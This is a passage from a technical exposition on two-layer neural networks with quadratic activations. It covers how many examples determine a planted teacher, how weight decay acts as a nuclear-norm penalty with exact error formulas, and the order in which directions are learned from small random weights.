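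For narrow networks, Soltani and Hegde, in *Fast and Provable Algorithms for Learning Two-Layer Polynomial Neural Networks*, "lift" the problem. Instead of training the neurons' weights in the usual way, they estimate the matrix S directly, under the condition that its rank is at most m. This is a standard low-rank matrix estimation problem, and they adapt three algorithms from that field. They prove that all three converge linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, and need a nearly optimal number of examples.

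Lifting alone does not remove bad points. A typical method for low-rank estimation takes a gradient step on the whole matrix and then keeps only the m eigenvalues of largest size. On the four examples, starting from the stuck matrix (7/3)x₂², a gradient step of size η adds (20/3)η·x₁². If η is below 0.35, the new eigenvalue is smaller than 7/3, so the truncation deletes it and returns the method to the stuck matrix. Guarantees for such algorithms therefore need assumptions about the inputs, typically that they spread evenly enough over all directions, as Gaussian inputs do. In return, limiting the rank reduces the number of unknowns. A symmetric matrix of rank m has dm − m(m−1)/2 free parameters, which for d = 100 and m = 5 is 490, compared with 5,050 without the rank limit.

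## A planted network: how many examples determine it, and what is recovered

A student network can fit its training data perfectly and still compute the wrong function. Suppose a teacher has the neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1), and so computes x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². It labels the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with 2 and 1. A student fits both labels if the diagonal entries of its matrix S are 2 and 1. Its off-diagonal entry s can be anything between −√2 and √2, because S is positive semidefinite throughout that range. On the new input (1, −1) the teacher outputs 1, but students that fit the data can output anything from 0.17 to 5.83. The landscape theorems only guarantee that training ends at one of the students that fit the data.

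### About d²/2 examples for a wide teacher

The training data give n linear equations for the d(d+1)/2 entries of S, so they determine S once the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices. This requires at least d(d+1)/2 examples, which is 45,150 for d = 300, and for Gaussian inputs that many are enough with probability 1.

Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2025), in *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations*, prove that the spanning condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the teacher's weight matrix W* has full rank d. If the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ do not span the symmetric matrices, some nonzero symmetric matrix C satisfies xᵢᵀCxᵢ = 0 on every training input. The teacher's matrix T has only positive eigenvalues, so T + εC remains positive semidefinite for small ε. A student with this matrix has zero training loss but computes a different function.

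*Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) also studies how gradient descent reaches the teacher, and describes an "energy barrier" between rank-deficient weights and W*. With unlimited Gaussian data, the barrier follows from the average squared error given in the previous section, 2‖S − T‖² + (tr(S − T))². A matrix S of rank below d differs from T by at least λ, the smallest eigenvalue of T, so every rank-deficient student has an error of at least 2λ². The exact minimum is 2λ²(d+2)/(d+1), which gives 8/3 for the teacher 2x₁² + x₂², the error already found for the best single neuron. Since λ is the square of the smallest singular value of W*, the barrier grows as the fourth power of that singular value.

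The landscape proof showed that when the student is at least as wide as the input, every saddle has rank-deficient weights. All saddles therefore lie at or above the barrier, so gradient descent that starts below it and takes small steps never reaches one. Gamarnik and colleagues show that, with polynomially many examples, gradient descent started this way converges to the global optimum, and the trained student has almost no error on new data.

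However, starting below the barrier can require a very wide teacher. If the teacher's m neurons have independent standard Gaussian weights, its matrix is roughly m times the identity, with random deviations of about √m in each entry. A student that starts at exactly m times the identity has an error of about 2md², while the barrier is about 2m² when m is much larger than d. The student therefore starts below the barrier only if m exceeds roughly d², which is 90,000 neurons for d = 300. Gamarnik and colleagues do say that the network must be "sufficiently overparameterized". If the teacher has fewer than d neurons, λ is zero and there is no barrier.

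### Narrow teachers and the 2020 conjecture

Fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples can determine a narrow teacher. Let the teacher be the single neuron (1, 0), which labels the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with 1 and 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on the diagonal has zeros throughout its row, so the second label forces the off-diagonal entry s to be 0, and the two examples determine all three unknowns. The argument with T + εC fails here because T has a zero eigenvalue, which a small change can make negative.

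Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied this case with Gaussian inputs, a teacher with m* neurons, where m* can be smaller than d, and a student with at least d neurons. They proved that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, from a random start, converges to zero training loss. The remaining question is how many examples make the teacher's matrix the only one with zero loss.

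For a one-neuron teacher, the proven threshold is 2d examples. When d is large and the number of examples n is at most 2d, other matrices almost certainly fit the data too. Above 2d, there is a positive probability that only the teacher fits, though the theorem does not show that this probability is close to 1. The proof uses the fact that subtracting a rank-one teacher from a positive semidefinite matrix leaves at most one negative eigenvalue. A wrong fit therefore requires all the inputs, after some sign flips, to lie on the surface of one elliptical cone.

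For wider teachers they offered a heuristic count:

n = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2

For d = 300 and m* = 60 this gives 16,470. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues write the difference S − T in coordinates where the teacher uses only the first 60 directions. The symmetric 60 × 60 block for those directions has 1,830 independent entries, and the block linking them to the other 240 directions has 14,400. They then diagonalize the remaining 240 × 240 block and count only its 240 diagonal entries.

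In their simulations, gradient descent recovered the teacher at about the predicted number of examples for d = 4, 8 and 16. They also used the string method, which finds a low-loss path from the student's starting matrix to the teacher's. For one-neuron teachers with d = 4, 6 and 8 and n below 2d − 1, the path reached zero training loss before it reached the teacher, so it passed through a matrix that fit the training examples but was not the teacher's.

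The teacher's width also affects training time. With unlimited data, the loss eventually falls exponentially if m* ≥ d but only like 1/t² if m* < d. When m* < d, some of the student's eigenvalues have to shrink to zero, and their speed is proportional to their square. Runs with d = 8 showed the slow decay for teachers with 2 and 4 neurons and the fast decay for 8 and 16.

### The 2025 threshold

Erba and colleagues derived a different number for the interpolation threshold, the point at which only one positive semidefinite matrix still fits the data. They let d grow with κ = m*/d fixed, and for κ ≤ 1 and vanishing noise they found

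n/d² = (1 + 2κ − κ²)/4

For d = 300 and m* = 60, κ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.34 × 90,000 = 30,600 examples, nearly twice the conjectured 16,470. They call the conjecture incorrect for teachers whose width is proportional to d, partly because a positive semidefinite matrix can fit even random labels when there are fewer than d²/4 examples, which is 22,500 here.

A count that treats the last block differently reproduces their formula. The 16,230 entries of S − T that involve the teacher's 60 directions are free. The 240 × 240 block has 28,920 entries, but it has to be positive semidefinite because T is zero there. By a general rule of convex geometry, the cone of positive semidefinite matrices behaves like a space of half its dimension when intersected with random linear equations, so the block counts for 14,460. The total is 30,690, which agrees with the formula's 30,600 up to terms that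 become negligible for large d.

This also shows which unknowns the 2020 count misses. The 240 directions can always be rotated to make the block diagonal, but the rotation differs between candidate matrices and is not known in advance. The heuristic counts only the diagonal entries and leaves out the rotation's 28,680 free parameters, so it is wrong for a teacher of this width.

### Does the disagreement come from centring?

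The two papers analyse slightly different networks. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use plain squares, so the output is xᵀSx up to scaling. Erba and colleagues subtract from each squared neuron its average over Gaussian inputs, so the output is xᵀSx − tr S. When d = 300, adding ε to every diagonal entry of S raises the plain output by about 300ε, but it changes the centred output by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation about 24ε. One can therefore estimate the trace of S by averaging the plain labels, but the centred labels contain little information about it.

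Centring the labels greatly raises the threshold for narrow teachers. For a one-neuron teacher with plain labels, the 2020 theorem gives a threshold of 2d, which is 600 examples at d = 300. With centred labels the threshold is about 22,500, or d²/4. The comparison with d²/4 therefore doesn't count against the conjecture in its original setting, where the proven one-neuron threshold is far lower.

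The conjecture still fails with plain labels, and another result of Erba and colleagues shows why. They calculate how many examples are needed before the teacher's matrix has the smallest trace of all those that fit the centred labels, which is the recovery threshold for vanishing weight decay. For κ = 0.2 their equations give 0.256d², or about 23,000 examples. With fewer examples, some matrix fits the centred labels with a smaller trace than the teacher's. Others fit with a larger trace, because the student can still add a positive semidefinite matrix without changing its fit to those labels. Some weighted average of a matrix of each kind has exactly the teacher's trace, so it fits the plain labels as well. Its rank is higher than T's, so it is a wrong fit.

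At 16,470 examples, the data do not determine the teacher under either convention. Above 23,000, plain labels should determine it, because they fix the trace to leading order. This trace argument is a heuristic that Erba and colleagues do not state. Allowing for the centring reduces the gap between the two counts from about 14,000 examples to about 6,500. For teachers with many neurons but far fewer than d, the corrected threshold approaches 3m*d, three times the conjectured one.

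The small simulations could hardly have revealed the error, since for d = 16 and m* = 4 the conjecture gives 70 examples and the corrected large-d formula gives about 75. The conjecture's extra terms are negligible at d = 300 but make up much of the total at d = 16.

These reductions in the number of examples all depend on the output weights being positive. A bilinear layer with at least d hidden units can represent every symmetric matrix, including those with negative eigenvalues. If the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ don't span the space of symmetric matrices, adding any multiple of C to S gives another perfect fit, however narrow the teacher is. For d = 300, determining the function therefore takes at least 45,150 examples. With fewer, what a bilinear layer learns depends on which perfect fit the training method reaches.

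### The best any method can do

A method that uses more information about the teacher can need fewer examples. In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) calculate the lowest test error any method can reach when the teacher has random Gaussian weights. The learner knows the teacher's width, the distribution of its weights and the amount of noise, but not the weights. The optimal prediction is then the average output of all possible teachers, weighted by how probable each is given the data.

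Without noise, they find that the optimal error falls to zero at

n/d² = κ − κ²/2 for κ ≤ 1

and at n/d² = ½ for wider teachers. With d = 300 and m* = 60 the formula gives 16,200 examples. This is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank 60, to leading order, so it is also the leading part of the 2020 conjecture. The conjecture therefore amounted to saying that a student with no limit on its rank needs no more examples than the best method that knows the rank exactly.

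For narrow teachers with up to m*d/2 examples, the best method does no better than one that ignores the data. Beyond that, the optimal error falls, reaching zero at m*d. With noise, the error never reaches zero but approaches it as n/d² grows.

Maillard and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not a proof. Xu, Maillard and colleagues later proved the predictions for the optimal error in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025), assuming some label noise and κ ≠ 1. They expect the noise assumption can be relaxed.

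The GAMP-RIE algorithm should reach the optimum in polynomial time. It alternates between estimating T from the labels and cleaning the estimate by keeping its eigenvectors and correcting its eigenvalues. Maillard and colleagues show that its predicted error matches the optimal error in every case they examined, assuming the problem with the real inputs behaves like an equivalent Gaussian problem.

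On noiseless data, ordinary gradient descent on a student with the same width as the teacher ended with about twice the optimal error. Averaging the outputs of many students trained from different random starts brought the error close to the optimum. Both findings would make sense if each run picked a network at random from all those that fit the data. The student and the teacher would then be independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared distance between them would be twice that from either one to the mean. Maillard and colleagues observed this only in experiments and leave a proof open.

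| Condition, for d = 300 and a 60-neuron teacher | Examples |
|---|---|
| Best possible method, without noise (Maillard and colleagues) | 16,200 |
| Only the teacher fits, as conjectured by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues | 16,470 |
| Only one positive semidefinite matrix fits, plain labels (heuristic) | about 23,000 |
| Only one positive semidefinite matrix fits, centred labels (Erba and colleagues) | 30,600 |
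| Only one symmetric matrix fits | 45,150 |

### Recovering the function without the neurons

In all these results, "recovering the teacher" means recovering S. If W and W* have the same width and WᵀW = W*ᵀW*, then W = QW* for some orthogonal matrix Q, a rotation or reflection that mixes the neurons. Every choice of Q gives the same outputs on every input, so no amount of data can identify the teacher's neurons.

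The teacher from the start of this section, with neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1), has the matrix

S = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Its eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382, with unit eigenvectors (0.851, 0.526) and (0.526, −0.851). Neither eigenvector points along a neuron. The first lies 32° from (1, 0) and 13° from (1, 1), and the second is more than 55° from both. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and the neurons are 45° apart, so the eigenvectors could not have matched both neurons. Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives a third description of the same function, with neurons (1.376, 0.851) and (0.325, −0.526).

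Even when the teacher's neurons are nearly perpendicular and S is recovered exactly, the eigenvectors of S can all be far from the neurons. Two random Gaussian neurons in 300 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.06. But if the teacher has 60 of them, the small overlaps add up. They spread the nonzero eigenvalues of S from about 0.3 to 2.1 times their average and largely determine the directions of the eigenvectors. Each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue mixes all 60 neurons, and its typical cosine with any one of them is about 1/√60, or 0.13.

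The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues still span the same space as the neurons, so they show which input directions matter and how many there are. When all eigenvalues are positive, the top eigenvector is the unit-length input that produces the largest output. In the example, (0.851, 0.526) gives 2.618, whereas the unit vector along (1, 1) gives 2.5 and (1, 0) gives 2. When a single eigenvalue dominates, as in the digit puzzle that Pearce and colleagues solved from the weights, there is almost no mixing, so the eigenvector is the neuron up to its sign. When several eigenvalues are sizeable, finding the neurons requires more information, such as a second output that combines the same neurons with different weights.

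## A network trained with weight decay: low-rank solutions and exact error formulas

When many interaction matrices fit the training data, the best solution under weak weight decay is the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which usually has low rank. The theory of Erba and colleagues predicts its eigenvalues and test error.

### From squared weights to the nuclear norm

With output weights of 1, the sum of squared weights equals tr S, the nuclear norm of S, because each diagonal entry of WᵀW adds up the squared weights that read one input. Weight decay of strength λ therefore depends on the weights only through S, and training amounts to minimizing

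Σᵢ (xᵢᵀSxᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ tr S

over all positive semidefinite matrices S. Both terms are convex in S, and the width plays no part once m is at least d. For 300 inputs and the same λ, the best network with 300 neurons therefore computes the same function as the best one with 30,000.

When the output weights have both signs, S is a difference P − N of two positive semidefinite matrices, and the penalty is λ(tr P + tr N). Adding the same nonzero positive semidefinite matrix to P and N leaves S unchanged but raises the penalty. Erba and colleagues show that the split with the smallest penalty puts the positive eigenvalues of S into P and the negative ones into N, so the penalty is again λ times the nuclear norm of S. This requires at least d neurons of each sign.

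Weight decay also acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on S in a bilinear layer with one output, at least d hidden units and D fixed at 1. The squared entries of L and R add up to at least twice the nuclear norm of S, and the smallest weights that produce S reach this bound. For example, the unit for x₁x₂ has L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), so its squared weights add up to 2, and its S has nuclear norm 1. If training also changes the output weights, ordinary weight decay becomes a different penalty on S. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021) gets the nuclear norm back with a cubic penalty on all the weights.

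### Why some eigenvalues become exactly zero

A simpler problem is to estimate a positive semidefinite matrix from a noisy copy Y by finding the S that minimizes the sum of squared differences from Y plus 2θ tr S. The solution keeps the eigenvectors of Y and replaces each eigenvalue y by max(y − θ, 0), which is called soft thresholding. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0.2 and θ is 0.5, the result is 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank drops from 3 to 2. A ridge penalty, θ times the sum of the squared entries of S, instead divides every eigenvalue by 1 + θ, which gives 2, 0.67 and 0.13 and leaves the rank unchanged.

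It may seem odd that weight decay produces exact zeros, since it is itself a ridge penalty on W. The reason is that the weights enter the function squared. For a single eigenvalue s = w², the loss (w² − y)² + 2θw² has the slope

4w(w² − y + θ)

Near w = 0, the gradients of the data term and the penalty both shrink in proportion to w. If y is smaller than θ, gradient descent moves w toward zero from every starting point. If s itself is the weight, the data gradient still pushes s away from zero at s = 0, where the ridge penalty has no gradient, so s never becomes exactly zero.

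For real training data, the matrix M = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ from the landscape proof takes the place of the noisy copy. With weight decay, the gradient is zero when W(M + ½λI) = 0. At the global minimum, −vᵀMv ≤ λ/2 for every unit vector v, with equality when v is an eigenvector of S with a nonzero eigenvalue. The quantity −vᵀMv measures how far the outputs fall short on inputs along v. The network does not use directions where this shortfall is below λ/2.

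Researchers in statistics and optimization used the nuclear norm before theorists applied it to quadratic networks. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, prove that minimizing the nuclear norm finds this matrix if the equations roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For a d × d matrix of rank r, several kinds of random equations have this property with high probability once there are on the order of r·d·log d of them. The result does not specify the constant in this bound, so it cannot be used to predict the error at a given number of examples.

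### The error formula

Erba and colleagues supply the constants for Gaussian inputs. The teacher has m* neurons, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The theorem describes the limit of large d with α = n/d² and κ = m*/d held fixed, and with a student at least as wide as the input. The student computes

f(x) = tr[S(xxᵀ − I)]/√d, with S = WᵀW/√(md)

The output is centred, and its scaling depends on the width. The same penalty on S therefore requires a different λ at each width, so the formula uses λ̃ = λ√(m/d). The test error e is half the average squared difference between student and teacher on new inputs. It equals 1/d times the sum of the squared entries of S − S*, where S* is the teacher's matrix.

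According to the theorem, the trained matrix has the eigenvalues and the error of a soft-thresholded noisy copy of S*. Add δZ to S*, where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian entries with variance about 1/d, whose own eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2. Then subtract λ̃ε from every eigenvalue and set the negative results to zero. No such noisy copy exists during training, but the outcome is statistically the same. The noise level δ and the number ε, which sets the threshold, are the unique solution of two equations:

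4αδ − δ/ε = ∂₁J(δ, λ̃ε)

Q + Δ/2 + 2αδ² − δ²/ε = J(δ, λ̃ε) − λ̃ε ∂₂J(δ, λ̃ε)

Here Q is the average squared eigenvalue of S*, which is 1 + κ for a teacher with random weights of variance 1. The function J(a, b) is the average squared eigenvalue that remains after adding noise of level a and thresholding at b:

J(a, b) = ∫ μₐ(x)(x − b)² dx, taken over x > b

where μₐ is the distribution of the eigenvalues of S* + aZ. The symbols ∂₁ and ∂₂ stand for the derivatives of J with respect to its first and second argument. The test error is then

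e = 2αδ² − Δ/2

Solving for δ² gives δ² = (2e + Δ)/(4α). The numerator is the average squared error on a new noisy label. So the noise in the learned matrix comes from both the label noise and the student's remaining errors, and it shrinks with more examples.

Let p = d²∂₁J/(4δ) be the effective number of parameters of the fit, which is d²/2 if the threshold removes nothing and smaller otherwise. The first equation then becomes ε = d²/(4(n − p)), so ε grows without limit as p approaches n. Together with the theorem's formula for the training loss, this implies that the average squared error on the training labels is (1 − p/n)² times the error on new noisy labels. For example, if p = n/2, the training error is one quarter of the error on new noisy labels.

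The theorem also predicts the singular values of W, scaled by (md)^(1/4). The fraction of them that are exactly zero equals the share of eigenvalues of S* + δZ below λ̃ε. The others have density 2x·μ_δ(x² + λ̃ε), because each squared singular value is an eigenvalue of S.

### How the proof works, and what happens below width d

The proof first replaces each matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√d by a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries. Gradually rotating one kind of matrix into the other leaves the minimum loss unchanged in the limit, which justifies the replacement. The argument requires tr[S(xxᵀ − I)] to be approximately Gaussian. This approximation is good when many directions each contribute a little, but poor when a single neuron dominates, because the square of a Gaussian is far from Gaussian.

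The second step uses approximate message passing, the method behind GAMP-RIE, with soft thresholding to clean the eigenvalues. An extra term removes the correlations that build up between iterations, so the matrix thresholded at each iteration looks like S* plus fresh Gaussian noise. A short recursion tracks the size of this noise. Because the problem is convex, the algorithm's fixed point is the global minimum of the training loss, and the fixed point of the recursion gives the two equations.

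When the student has fewer than d neurons, the theorem still applies as long as it has at least as many neurons as the rank of the unrestricted solution. For a narrower student, the optimization problem is non-convex and the proof fails. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, propose equations for this case in which the student keeps only its m largest eigenvalues. They derive the equations with methods from statistical physics and do not prove them, but the predictions match trained networks at d = 400, even for a single neuron. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, analyse the long-time dynamics of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Girardin and colleagues report that the two approaches lead to the same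 equations.

### Checks against trained networks

Erba and colleagues ran plain gradient descent for 10,000 steps at d = 300, on noiseless labels from a teacher with κ = 0.2. The test errors, averaged over 16 random draws of teacher and data, matched the predicted curve even where they were very small. With noise of variance 0.5 and λ = 0.02, they trained the network with LBFGS, a faster optimizer, at d = 300, and solved the matrix problem with a convex solver at d = 50 and d = 100. Both sets of results agreed with the formula. At d = 400, the singular values of 16 trained networks also followed the predicted distribution.

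These experiments show that gradient descent reaches the predicted solution and that the large-d limit is accurate at moderate sizes. They use only the Gaussian inputs and quadratic teachers that the theorem assumes, so they are not evidence about other kinds of data.

### The recovery threshold

If the teacher has many neurons but far fewer than d, the recovery threshold for vanishing weight decay is

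n = 3m*d

A short calculation gives the factor 3. Suppose the student has almost recovered the teacher, so δ is small. The noise eigenvalues reach up to 2δ, so the threshold must be 2δ to remove them. This threshold also lowers each of the teacher's eigenvalues by 2δ, which adds 4δ² to the squared error for each teacher direction. The noise also tilts each direction slightly, which adds another 2δ². With κd teacher directions, the test error is 6κδ². This error determines the noise, because δ² = e/(2α) when Δ = 0, so the new δ² is 3κ/α times the old one. If α is greater than 3κ, the noise shrinks to zero and the student recovers the teacher exactly.

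A method that removed the noise without lowering the teacher's eigenvalues would have an error of only 2κδ² and would need m*d examples, as few as the best possible method. So two thirds of the examples that weight decay needs compensate for its shrinking of the eigenvalues. With output weights of both signs, the threshold acts on positive and negative eigenvalues alike, and the same calculation gives 3m*d, where m* is now the rank of the target. For a bilinear layer with 300 inputs and a target of rank 3, this is 2,700 examples. The layer would need 45,150 examples for only one matrix to fit them.

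For narrow teachers, the error curve has a closed form. The error is 1 up to m*d/2 examples, no better than ignoring the data. It falls to 0.89 at m*d examples and 0.31 at 2m*d, and reaches zero at 3m*d. Erba and colleagues obtain this curve by letting d grow first and κ shrink afterwards, so it does not cover a teacher with one or two neurons. Wider teachers need fewer examples per neuron to reach zero error. Solving the general formula gives a threshold of about 2.3m*d examples at κ = 0.01, 1.6m*d at κ = 0.1 and 1.3m*d at κ = 0.2. For κ ≥ 1, the threshold is d²/2.

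The threshold was already known. In *The Phase Transition of Matrix Recovery from Gaussian Measurements*, Donoho, Gavish and Montanari (2013) found in extensive experiments on general and positive semidefinite matrices that the number of measurements needed for nuclear-norm recovery matches the worst-case error of the best soft thresholding on a noisy matrix. The formula from the network's equations gives the same threshold.

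### The peak in the test error

With noisy labels and weak weight decay, more data can make the network worse. As the amount of data grows, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where p equals n in the equations, and then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent. Below the threshold, many matrices fit the noisy labels, and weight decay favours a small one. Above it, no matrix fits exactly, and the noise in different labels partly averages out. At the threshold, only one matrix fits, so the student learns that matrix however much noise it contains.

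With positive output weights, the peak in the error is finite. At d = 300 and κ = 0.2 it lies between 22,500 and 30,600 examples, and it moves toward 22,500 as the noise grows. With output weights of both signs, the peak is at d²/2, or 45,000 examples, and Erba and colleagues find that the error there diverges as the weight decay goes to zero. A bilinear layer trained without enough weight decay is therefore more vulnerable to this peak than a network of positive squares. Martin and colleagues also find double descent when gradient descent runs for a long time.

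Stronger weight decay removes the peak. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the error falls with the number of examples when the teacher's eigenvalues decrease as a power law. With the best λ, the error falls at the best rate any method can achieve. Girardin and colleagues find that, for the same kind of teacher, limiting the width or deleting the small eigenvalues after training can also achieve this rate.

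### Comparison with kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression on the products xⱼxₖ fits the same matrix S with a penalty on its squared entries. This penalty is the same for a matrix with one eigenvalue of 1 and a matrix with 100 eigenvalues of 0.1, because the squared eigenvalues sum to 1 in both cases, although the nuclear norms are 1 and 10. The kernel method's error therefore depends on the teacher only through its overall size Q, while the network's error depends on all the eigenvalues.

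This makes a large difference to the number of examples needed. Without noise and with a vanishing ridge penalty, the kernel method projects S* onto the space that the training data span, so a fraction 1 − 2n/d² of the initial squared error remains. For d = 300, a teacher with 60 neurons and 23,000 examples, 49% of the initial error remains with the kernel method, whereas a quadratic network trained with vanishing weight decay has already recovered the teacher. The kernel method needs about 45,000 examples to recover the teacher, whatever the teacher's width.

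*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares full training with training a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights, which is a kernel method. With unlimited data and a quadratic target, both reach zero error when the network has more neurons than input dimensions. With fewer neurons, the gap between their errors can be arbitrarily large. So for wide networks, weight decay on W reduces the number of examples needed, but the kernel method could learn the same targets with enough data.

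### Limits of the theorem

Erba and colleagues list the random inputs, the quadratic activation, the single hidden layer and the required width as their main limitations. The labels must also come from a quadratic teacher. The theorem covers inputs that only behave as if they were Gaussian, but it is doubtful that activations meet even this condition when a few features are strong on some inputs and absent on most. The theorem describes the minimum of a loss with an explicit penalty. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient steps, so its solutions need not minimize that loss.

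### What low rank shows about the surviving directions

Weight decay produces exact zeros in the spectrum even when there is nothing to learn. If the labels are pure noise (S* = 0) and weight decay is very weak, then for d = 300 and 9,000 examples the two equations give a matrix that fits every label exactly and has a rank of only about 79. None of those 79 directions reflects any signal. The matrix has a test error of 0.47Δ, while a network that always outputs zero would have zero test error.

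Noise eigenvalues extend up to 2δ, so when λ̃ε is at least 2δ, weight decay removes all of them and only directions that stand out from the noise survive. Defilippis and colleagues describe the spectrum under weaker decay as a bulk of small eigenvalues, which come from fitted noise, and a few larger outliers, whose eigenvectors align with the teacher's strongest directions. They apply the equations well outside the range where the proof holds, but simulations with d between 100 and 800 agree closely with the predictions. Because the rank includes the bulk, a gap between bulk and outliers is much better evidence of what the network learned about the teacher than the rank is.

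An outlier whose eigenvalue is only slightly above the noise level can be a poor match for the direction that generated the labels. By a standard result on random matrices, a teacher eigenvalue s in noise of level δ produces an outlier only if s > δ, and the squared cosine between the learned and true directions is then 1 − δ²/s². The angle between them is 42° for s = 1.5δ and 12° for s = 5δ.

A low learned rank also does not show that the target has low rank, because noise hides the weaker directions when there are too few examples. If the teacher's eigenvalues fall like 1/i^γ and weight decay is weak, the number of outliers grows like (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). With γ = 1.25, the student needs about 5.7 times as many examples to learn twice as many directions.

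More data do not guarantee the correct rank either. *Consistency of trace norm minimization* (2007) studies a matrix of fixed size as n grows, with a nuclear-norm penalty added to the average loss. If the penalty shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate converges to the true matrix, but the probability that its rank is wrong approaches 1. If the penalty shrinks exactly like 1/√n, the probability of the correct rank approaches a value between 0 and 1. If the penalty shrinks more slowly, the rank is correct only under further conditions on the data and the true matrix.

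In the theorem, a direction is meaningful if it correlates with the teacher's, but a researcher studying a real model has no teacher to compare with. Retraining on the same data from different random weights doesn't help, because every run that reaches the minimum ends at the same matrix, including its fitted noise. Training two models on separate samples gives a better test, because the noise matrix δZ differs between them while the teacher's directions stay the same.

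## Training from small random weights: the order in which directions are learned

Weight decay produces low-rank solutions by penalizing the nuclear norm. Small starting weights can have a similar effect without any penalty. A quadratic network that starts near zero learns its teacher's strongest directions first, and training may stop before it learns the weak ones.

### One growth curve per direction

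Take centred labels and unlimited Gaussian data, so that the loss depends only on the distance between the student's matrix S = WᵀW and the teacher's matrix T. Up to a constant that sets the unit of time, the loss is ¼‖WᵀW − T‖². Its gradient is W(WᵀW − T), so gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, follows

dW/dt = W(T − S)

and therefore

dS/dt = TS + ST − 2S²

If S has the same eigenvectors as T, each eigenvalue s of S evolves independently of the others. With τ for the teacher's eigenvalue in that direction,

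ds/dt = 2s(τ − s)

s(t) = τ / (1 + (τ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2τt))

where s₀ is the starting value. While s is small it grows exponentially at rate 2τ, and it levels off when it reaches τ. It gets halfway at time ln(τ/s₀ − 1)/(2τ). The table follows a teacher with eigenvalues 2 and 1 and a student that starts at 10⁻⁸ in both directions.

| Time | Student's first eigenvalue | Student's second eigenvalue | Loss |
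|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 1.248 |
| 5 | 1.416 | 0.0002 | 0.335 |
| 7 | 2.000 | 0.012 | 0.244 |
| 9 | 2.000 | 0.396 | 0.091 |
| 12 | 2.000 | 0.996 | 0.000 |

The loss stays near 1.25, drops to about 0.25, and plateaus there before dropping to zero. The two directions reach half their final values at times 4.8 and 9.2. A smaller s₀ lengthens the plateaus but not the drops. Whatever s₀ is, the first direction takes 1.1 time units to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, and the second takes 2.2. On the middle plateau, the student is close to the saddle where it has learned only the direction with eigenvalue 2.

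Random starting weights do not share the teacher's eigenvectors, but learning proceeds in almost the same way. While S is negligible, dW/dt ≈ WT, so every neuron's weight along the teacher's j-th eigenvector grows like e^(τⱼt). On the middle plateau, almost all neurons therefore point along the same line. When the network learns the second direction, each neuron gains a component along it in proportion to its random starting weight in that direction. The steps are visible in the eigenvalues of S, but no neuron specializes in one direction.

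A bilinear layer with D fixed at 1 behaves the same way, except that it has both positive and negative squares. The positive squares grow along eigenvectors of T with positive eigenvalues and the negative squares along those with negative eigenvalues, both at a rate proportional to |τ|. For the target x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½, the layer learns the two directions at the same time.

With plain labels, the trace enters the loss and changes when each direction is learned. For the teacher 2x₁² + x₂², the initial growth rates are 7 and 5 instead of 4 and 2, in the same units. The first eigenvalue then overshoots to 7/3, the best value for a single neuron, and falls back to 2 as the second eigenvalue grows.

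### Why a small start favours low rank

With a finite training set, the matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ plays the role of T at the start of training, because the outputs are close to zero and so the residuals are close to −yᵢ. We can compute its eigenvectors from the data before training. Some reflect the teacher, and others reflect only the particular sample.

A direction of strength τ that starts at size ε takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/(2τ) to reach full size. In that time, a weaker direction of strength μ grows only to ε^(1−μ/τ), which is 10⁻⁶ for ε = 10⁻⁸ and μ = τ/4. If the strong directions already fit the labels, the residuals vanish and the weak directions stop growing at this negligible size. The student then ends with a matrix of nearly the teacher's rank, although it could have had any rank up to d.

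In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2018), Li, Ma and Zhang proved that this works without weight decay. Gradient descent on a full d × d weight matrix, started close to zero, approximately recovers a positive semidefinite matrix of rank r when the number of random linear measurements is on the order of d·r², up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses restricted isometry, the condition on the measurements in the nuclear-norm theorem of Recht, Fazel and Parrilo. With modifications, it also covers quadratic networks.

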